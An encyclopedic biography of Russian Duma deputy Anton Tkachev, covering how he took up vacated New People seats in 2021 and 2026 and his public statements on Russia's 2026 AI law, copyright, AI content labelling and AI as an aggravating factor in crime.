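# Anton Tkachev: career and digital-policy work in the Russian State Duma

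## Education, early work and the Duma seat he took over in 2021

Anton Olegovich Tkachev (Антон Олегович Ткачёв, born 31 March 1994 in Voronezh) is a Russian politician and a member of the State Duma, the lower house of the Russian parliament, for the New People party. He first entered the Duma in October 2021 and returned in November 2026, after missing a seat in that year's election. He has sat on the Duma Committee on Digital Development and Artificial Intelligence since 17 November 2026, according to Парламентская газета's *Депутат Ткачев вошел в состав Комитета Госдумы по цифровому развитию* (2026). He is a different person from Anton Nemkin, who belongs to the same committee and whom the press often quotes on AI, and from Alexey Tkachov of the ruling United Russia party.

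### The State Duma and New People

Half of the Duma's 450 seats go to the winners of individual districts. The other half go to parties that win at least 5% of the national vote, in proportion to their vote. In Life.ru's *Депутаты Госдумы IX созыва 2026* (2026), a roster of the members elected in 2026, the party-list seats of five parties add up to 225.

Each party names its list candidates before the vote. Some stand in a national section at the top of the list, and the rest stand in regional groups, each covering one or more regions. The list has far more names than the party has seats to fill, so a candidate can miss a seat even when the party clears the threshold. Those who miss out may still enter the Duma later if a deputy from the same list leaves.

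Alexey Nechayev, the businessman behind the cosmetics company Faberlic, founded New People in 2020. He also leads its group in the current Duma, according to Государственная Дума's *Алексей Нечаев возглавит фракцию «Новые люди» в Государственной Думе девятого созыва* (2026). In its first Duma election, in September 2021, the party took about 5.3% of the vote, just above the 5% threshold. The 225 list seats were divided among the five parties that cleared the threshold, which together had about 89% of the vote. New People had close to 6% of those parties' combined vote and received 13 list seats, its only seats in that election.

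### Education and early work

Tkachev studied at two Moscow universities, the private Synergy University and the state-run Plekhanov Russian University of Economics. His degrees, subjects and graduation dates are unconfirmed. After graduating from Plekhanov, and before entering parliament, he stayed on to work at the university's digital economy centre.

He also became secretary of a council at the Chamber of Commerce and Industry of the Russian Federation, a national business association. The council's name and his dates of service are unconfirmed, and the post is weak evidence that he specialised in any particular field.

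Tkachev's first known party post was secretary of New People's branch in Voronezh Oblast, his home region, from 2020 to 2021. He therefore joined the party at or near its beginning and held regional office before its first Duma campaign.

### The transfer of October 2021

Tkachev did not receive a seat when New People first filled its 13 seats after the election of 17–19 September 2021. One went to Sergey Chudaev, a 25-year-old who had also graduated from Plekhanov. Chudaev became a deputy on 12 October, when the eighth convocation (the Duma's 2021–2026 term) began, and gave up the seat about a week later. He said he wanted to concentrate on his work in Udmurtia, a region west of the Urals.

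Some accounts date Chudaev's departure to 18 October and others to 19 October. The earlier date fits the news coverage better, since Russian media reported his resignation on the 18th. The discrepancy may arise because a deputy's written resignation and the Duma's formal decision to end that deputy's powers are separate acts, but no confirmed record of the Duma's decision settles it. Coverage on the 18th also named Tkachev as the replacement, so New People had evidently chosen him well before he received the seat on 27 October.

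When a list deputy resigns, the seat stays with the party and there is no by-election. Tkachev's second transfer, in 2026, shows how this works in practice:

- A New People deputy resigned in writing, and the Duma ended that deputy's powers.
- The party's central committee chose Tkachev for the vacancy, according to Коммерсантъ's *«Новые люди» передадут вакантный мандат в Госдуме бывшему депутату Ткачеву* (2026).
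- The Central Election Commission, which runs national elections, passed him the seat as a registered candidate from the same party's list and registered him as a deputy. The commission's announcement appears in Парламентская газета's *ЦИК передал вакантный мандат депутата Госдумы Антону Ткачеву* (2026).

Neither newspaper cites the article of election law behind the procedure, so it is unconfirmed how freely a party could choose a replacement in 2021, or whether it had to consider candidates from the departing deputy's regional group first. This matters because Chudaev's political work was in Udmurtia and Tkachev's was in Voronezh. If the 2021 transfer followed the same basic rule, Tkachev must have been a registered candidate on New People's list that year, but his place on it is also unconfirmed.

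Tkachev entered the Duma about two weeks into its five-year term. Коммерсантъ reported that during that term he became first deputy chair of the committee responsible for information policy and information technology.

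## Committee work and public statements on digital policy, 2021–2026

In his first term, Tkachev served on the Duma Committee on Information Policy, Information Technologies and Communications. By July 2026 he was a first deputy chair of the committee, and Russian news outlets quoted him under that title about the country's first AI law. His views on digital policy from earlier in the term are unconfirmed.

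### The information policy committee

The committee handled bills on the media, the internet, information technology and telecommunications. A Duma committee examines a bill before it reaches the full chamber, prepares the text for each of three readings and recommends which amendments to accept. The full Duma then votes on whether to pass the bill.

A first deputy chair usually stands in for the chair and handles work the chair delegates. Committee members decide by vote, so the first deputy chair does not control the committee. The dates when Tkachev joined the committee and became first deputy chair are unconfirmed.

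He shared the rank with others:

- Alexander Yushchenko, a Communist, held it in July 2026, according to Лента.ру's *В Госдуме высказались о возвращении Telegram* (2026).
- Marina Kim of A Just Russia held it in August 2026, according to Вести.ru's *В ГД не исключили, что скоро придется маркировать контент, созданный без ИИ* (2026).
- Anton Gorelkin of United Russia was first deputy to the committee's chair, Sergei Boyarsky, according to The Insider's *Theft, mistresses, and U.S. passports*. This is a critical investigation of several committee members and their part in restricting messengers and social media. Tkachev does not appear in it, and its allegations concern other people.

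A quotation from "the first deputy chair" may therefore come from someone other than Tkachev. Yushchenko, for example, told Lenta.ru in July 2026 that no talks were under way about restoring Telegram to full operation in Russia.

The spread of parties also suggests that the Duma's party groups divided these posts among themselves. When the next Duma elected its deputy committee chairs in October 2026, Speaker Vyacheslav Volodin said that every group, whatever its size, would have a part in committee decisions (Государственная Дума, *Избраны первые заместители и заместители председателей комитетов и комиссий Государственной Думы*, 2026). If the same custom applied in the previous term, Tkachev's rank may partly reflect his party's share of posts as well as his expertise.

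### Bills and proposals

Which digital bills Tkachev signed in 2021–2026 is unconfirmed. Four measures bear on his statements of July 2026, and all of them came from other people or bodies:

- The government submitted the AI law on 25 June 2026. The Duma approved it in first reading on 7 July, according to Ведомости's *Госдума одобрила в первом чтении законопроект о развитии технологий ИИ* (2026), and passed it in second and third readings the next day. President Vladimir Putin signed it on 26 July, according to Агентство «Москва»'s *В Госдуме считают лишним регулирование применения ИИ в корпоративных делах* (2026). It gives a legal basis for developing and using large foundation models, the general-purpose systems behind AI chatbots. Tkachev commented on the law after the Duma had passed it.
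- New People's group in the Duma prepared a copyright amendment to the AI bill. The party's leader, Alexey Nechayev, described it to the press on 8 July, according to Вести.ru's *Нечаев указал на уязвимость авторских прав при использовании ИИ* (2026). Tkachev's part in the drafting is unconfirmed, as is the amendment's outcome.
- The Investigative Committee, a federal agency that investigates serious crimes, drafted a bill to toughen punishment for crimes committed with AI and other digital tools. Tkachev supported it in public.
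- Communist deputies submitted a bill on mandatory AI labelling in August 2026, according to РИА Новости's *В Госдуму внесли проект о маркировке материалов, созданных с помощью ИИ* (2026). Tkachev has no confirmed part in it.

### "Sovereign" and "national" AI models

On 11 July, three days after the Duma passed the AI law, Tkachev explained two of its categories in Вести.ru's *Депутат: закон об ИИ в России позволяет сохранять баланс в развитии технологий* (2026). He said that a sovereign model is built in Russia entirely from Russian components, while a national model can draw on other countries' successes in particular parts of the system, but Russia must have its own servers to process the country's data.

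Tkachev called this a good balance, because Russia could use the best foreign technology and still keep its data secure. His argument concerns storing data on domestic servers, which would reduce the risk of sending it abroad but would not by itself remove a flaw in a foreign component.

He also expected the government to support developers, at least by combining the existing reliefs for IT companies on value added tax, profit tax and social contributions. He did not say how closely the government would target these reliefs.

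### Copyright and AI training

Tkachev discussed copyright the same day in Вести.ru's *В Госдуме намерены доработать вопрос об авторских правах в законе об ИИ* (2026). He said the subject belonged in the Civil Code and needed more work, and he warned against setting strict rules for AI too early. He argued that Russian developers would obey them while developers in the West or Asia might not, and that Russia could then become a "donor of valuable information" to its competitors.

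Three days earlier, Nechayev had said that AI should not simply take other people's work and that authors should be paid because they live on that income. Tkachev did not reject payment, so their views are compatible, but he focused on the position of Russian developers rather than on authors' earnings.

The law that Putin signed leaves developers considerable room. As Агентство «Москва» describes it:

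- Using AI to extract, compare or classify copyrighted material, or to find patterns in it, does not infringe copyright.
- Developers may train models on copyrighted works if they obtained access lawfully and no technical restriction prevents analysis of the work.

These provisions address only part of Tkachev's concern. They help Russian developers compete by letting them learn from more material, but looser domestic rules cannot stop foreign developers from using Russian works without permission.

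### AI content labelling

On 25 June 2026, the day the government submitted its AI bill, Москва 24's *В России могут обязать соцсети давать авторам возможность маркировать ИИ-контент* (2026) reported a proposal to require social networks to give authors a way to label text, images, sound or video as made with AI. Authors could choose whether to use the label. An agreement would set the content, format and procedure for the labels.

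The final version of the AI bill followed this approach. It did not require generated content to be labeled and only required platforms to give users the option, according to BFM.ru's *Маркировку ИИ-контента в России сделают добровольной* (2026).

Tkachev defended the voluntary approach in his copyright interview of 11 July. Labelling was a right "for now", he said, and platforms should use the time to prepare the technical means. He gave three reasons for not hurrying:

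- Russia would follow a labelling rule while others ignored it.
- The technology was changing quickly, and regulation should not hold it back.
- The government could settle many of the details by decree as circumstances changed, without a new law each time.

He did not rule out a duty to label later on.

Experts who spoke to BFM.ru thought voluntary labelling could leave room for self-regulation but would not by itself solve the problem of deepfakes (realistic fake images, video or voices) and fraud. Tkachev's reasons concern competition and timing and do not address this objection. A compulsory label would have a similar weakness, because fraudsters have a strong reason to leave it off.

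Other deputies took different positions. The Communist bill of August 2026 would place a duty on providers of access to large AI models. Andrei Svintsov, a deputy chair of the information policy committee, called compulsory labelling pointless in Говорит Москва's *Депутат ГД назвал бессмысленной идею маркировки ИИ-контента*. He argued that even an ordinary photo filter uses a simple form of AI, so everything would end up with a label. He said work was under way on the opposite approach, labelling material made without AI. Kim made a similar prediction on 23 August and compared such labels to those on produce grown without pesticides.

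Tkachev's own objection was narrower than Svintsov's. He argued against haste, and did not call labelling pointless.

### AI as an aggravating circumstance in crime

On 28 July Tkachev called for courts to treat the use of AI in a crime as an aggravating circumstance. He was responding to the Investigative Committee's draft bill on crimes committed with information and communication technologies, AI, VPNs and proxies. VPNs and proxies route internet traffic through another server, and people in Russia use them to reach blocked sites. The committee's head, Alexander Bastrykin, had announced the draft to Interfax.

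An aggravating circumstance allows a court to pass a heavier sentence for something that is already a crime.

Tkachev gave his reasons in *В Госдуме поддержали идею сделать ИИ отягчающим обстоятельством для преступников* (2026), an article from Звезда, the Russian Defence Ministry's television channel. He said fraudsters were already using AI to imitate the voices and faces of people's relatives. He also accused Ukrainian information-warfare units of producing fairly convincing deepfakes. He thought the deception was more dangerous because people increasingly trusted technology automatically and did not check the source.

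Tkachev compared AI to a gun. He said that a pistol is normal in sport shooting but its use in a killing is an aggravating circumstance, and that the same logic should apply to AI. Russia's Criminal Code already treats the use of a weapon this way. The comparison works best where AI makes the crime possible, as with a cloned voice, and less well where AI plays a minor part, such as correcting the spelling in a fraudster's letter. He did not say how much use of AI should justify a heavier sentence.

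Tkachev also cited a recent statement by Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, that AI was approaching a "technological singularity", which Tkachev took to mean a system that becomes superintelligent and fully autonomous. He said criminals with such a tool would be far more dangerous.

Tkachev said he had proposed the same rule while the relevant bill was being prepared. He did not identify the bill in his published remarks, and no text of his proposal has been confirmed.

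The VPN part of the draft also raised concern that ordinary VPN use might become illegal. A Duma representative said it would not, according to Москва 24's *В ГД заявили, что отягчающая роль VPN не сделает его использование незаконным* (2026). The speaker's identity is unconfirmed, so the statement should not be attributed to Tkachev. Tkachev supported the Investigative Committee's initiative as a whole, but the reasons he gave concerned only AI. According to the same Москва 24 article, also dated 28 July, the bill could be adopted in the autumn, after the election of a new Duma.

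### AI use inside companies

After Putin signed the AI law, Tkachev told the Moskva agency that he saw no need for a separate law on companies' use of AI and that ethical limits were enough.

The agency had asked him about a senior manager whom a Moscow engineering company dismissed for disclosing trade secrets. According to the company, she had blind-copied her personal email address when forwarding work documents. She had also uploaded documents from a protected internal system to DeepSeek, a Chinese AI service, which created a risk of interception. A Moscow court refused to reinstate her or to change the stated reason for her dismissal.

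Tkachev regarded this as a matter of "corporate hygiene" and considered uploading a confidential file to an AI service much the same as sending it over a social network. The court's decision partly supports his argument, because the company could act against the manager without a special AI law. But this single case concerned an employee who broke confidentiality, so it does not show whether existing rules would work equally well for other corporate uses of AI, such as automated decisions about staff.

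In the same interview, he said he expected the AI law's national models to be open to all citizens, with some protection but few serious restrictions. The law's other category, sovereign models, would probably serve closed parts of the economy and the security agencies, under stricter standards. Even there, he said, staff should not send out any secret, official-use or commercially restricted documents.

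### Sanctions

OFAC's *Sanctions List Search* lists Tkachev as a Duma member sanctioned under Executive Order 14024. The United States probably added him on 24 March 2022, when the U.S. Treasury (2022) announced sanctions on 328 Duma members in response to Russia's war against Ukraine. The United Kingdom also sanctioned him in 2022 over the war, and its sanctions appear in the database OpenSanctions.

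## The 2026 election and his return to the Duma

Tkachev stood for re-election in September 2026, heading one of New People's regional groups. The party won more seats than in 2021, but he was not among its deputies when the ninth convocation first met on 30 September. He returned about five weeks later, after another New People deputy resigned.

### The party list

New People's congress approved 382 candidates on 1 July, according to Российская газета's *«Новые люди» утвердили кандидатов на выборы в Госдуму* (2026). Of these, 83 stood in individual districts and 299 on the party list. The national part of the list had three names: Nechayev, the deputy speaker Vladislav Davankov, and Sardana Avksentyeva, a deputy head of the party's group in the Duma. The other 296 stood in 37 regional groups, averaging eight each.

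Парламентская газета reported that Tkachev was first in group 3, which covered the Belgorod, Voronezh and Kursk regions. He therefore had first claim on any seat the group won.

The congress also kept him on the party's Central Committee, as one of 13 continuing members. Kommersant reported that day that New People hoped to keep most of its sitting deputies and add about ten new figures.

### How the party's seats were divided

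New People took 7.96% of the national vote, according to УралПолит.Ru's *Два депутата покинули заксобрание Челябинской области ради работы в Госдуме* (2026). This gave the party 19 list seats, six more than in 2021.

The 2014 law on Duma elections sets out how a party's seats pass to its candidates:

1. Candidates in the national part of the list receive seats first.
2. Election officials add up the party's votes in all the regional groups and divide the total by the number of seats left. The result is a quota, the number of votes that earns one seat.
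3. They divide each group's votes by the quota. A group receives one seat for every whole quota.
4. Any seats still left go, one each, to the groups with the largest fractions of a quota remaining.
5. Within a group, seats go to candidates in the order of the list.

All three national candidates took seats, which left 16 list seats for 37 regional groups. The three appear in the new parliamentary group described in Российская газета's *«Новые люди» утвердили состав и выдвинули кандидатов на посты в Думе* (2026). Sergey Kurbatov was the parliamentary group's only district winner.

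One quota was therefore a sixteenth, or 6.25%, of the party's combined vote in the groups. An average group supplied a thirty-seventh of that vote, about 2.7%, or 0.43 of a quota. Such a group earned no seat outright and could win one only if its fraction ranked high enough in step 4. A group with 4% of the vote would have had 0.64 of a quota and a better chance, while one with 2% would have had 0.32. At least 21 of the 37 groups could not win a seat, and more would miss out if any group won two.

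First place in a group therefore did not guarantee a seat. The number of votes in group 3 is unconfirmed, so its fraction cannot be calculated here. The most likely explanation for Tkachev's absence is that the group won no seat, since he would have received the first one. He may instead have been offered a seat and declined it, but there is no confirmed evidence of that. It is also unconfirmed whether any other winner on the party's list declined a seat before the Duma met.

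Maxim Gulin, a New People candidate from Chelyabinsk Oblast in the Urals, did better. He lost in his district but entered the Duma through the party list. УралПолит.Ru describes him as first on the federal list, but that does not match the three national names the party announced. He was more likely first in a regional group. If so, he held the same kind of place as Tkachev, and their results differed because of how the party's vote was spread across the country.

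### Gorbashev's resignation

On 29 September, New People's parliamentary group unanimously approved its membership of 19 party-list deputies, РИА Новости reported. Kurbatov brought the total to 20, making the group the fourth-largest in the Duma, ahead of A Just Russia.

One of the 19 was Ilya Gorbashev, who stayed for about a month. Ведомости reported on 22 October, citing unnamed sources, that he would give up his seat. By 24 October the Duma commission on deputies' seats and income declarations had submitted a draft resolution to end his powers, with a vote planned for 27 October, according to Ведомости's *ГД 27 октября рассмотрит досрочное прекращение полномочий депутата Горбашева* (2026). The vote probably took place that day, and certainly by 29 October, when the party was already filling the vacancy.

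Gorbashev left at his own request, but his reasons are unconfirmed.

He was the third deputy to leave the new Duma early, as Коммерсантъ noted. The other two seats also went to experienced politicians:

- Irina Eliferova of United Russia gave up her seat, and the party passed it to Sholban Kara-ool, a former deputy speaker of the Duma.
- Konstantin Shagimuratov of A Just Russia gave up his, and the party passed it to Arsen Fadzaev, a former member of the upper house.

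Three such exchanges took place within a month, each in a different party, so it is plausible that parties use early resignations to bring in people they want in the chamber. This does not prove that anyone arranged Gorbashev's departure in advance. It was the second time Tkachev had gained a seat through a colleague's early resignation, after Chudaev's in October 2021.

### Why the party chose Tkachev

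New People's press service announced on 29 October that the party's central committee had decided to give Tkachev the seat. The party said he would continue to work on IT, the digital economy and new technologies. Коммерсантъ reported no explicit reason for the choice, but the party presented him as a specialist returning to his field.

In late September, the party put forward three committee chairs, ten first deputy chairs and two deputy chairs. Their committees covered subjects such as tourism, small business, the environment and health, according to Российская газета. None of these posts was on the digital development and AI committee, which the Duma created the next day, or on an information policy committee. Tkachev, a first deputy chair of the information policy committee in the previous Duma, was an obvious person to cover these subjects.

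His standing in the party may also have helped. He sat on the body that Коммерсантъ named as having chosen him, but Ведомости attributed the decision to the party's "central council". The two newspapers may be using different names for the same body. Whether Tkachev took part in the decision is unconfirmed.

The Central Election Commission completed the transfer on 3 November and announced it on its channel in Max, a Russian messaging service.

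### The digital development and AI committee

Tkachev received his committee place two weeks later, by a resolution that the Duma adopted in full session on 17 November. The resolution gave the committee nine members, whom Парламентская газета listed:

- Alexander Ivachev
- Marina Kim
- Zurab Makiev
- Anton Nemkin
- Vladimir Pechenkin
- Alexander Sidyakin
- Anton Tkachev
- Dmitry Shatunov
- Alexander Shelkovoy

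Kim had held the same rank as Tkachev on the information policy committee, so at least two of the nine had helped lead the Duma's earlier work on digital policy.

The Duma created the committee on 30 September, at the first sitting of the new convocation. The committee is named for AI, whereas the previous Duma handled the AI law alongside bills on the media and telecommunications. The official reason for the change is unconfirmed, as is the division of work with any committee that now handles information policy. The subjects Tkachev dealt with before the election, such as social networks and messengers, may therefore not all fall to his new committee.

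The committee's chair is also unconfirmed. Tkachev joined as a member, and the report of his appointment mentions no leading post. He could not have been elected a deputy chair in October, when the Duma filled those posts, because he did not yet have a seat. Whether he has received such a post since 17 November is unconfirmed.

The same is true of any proposals or statements he has made on AI since his return. He made his earlier comments on AI before the election, so they are not positions he took as a member of the new committee.
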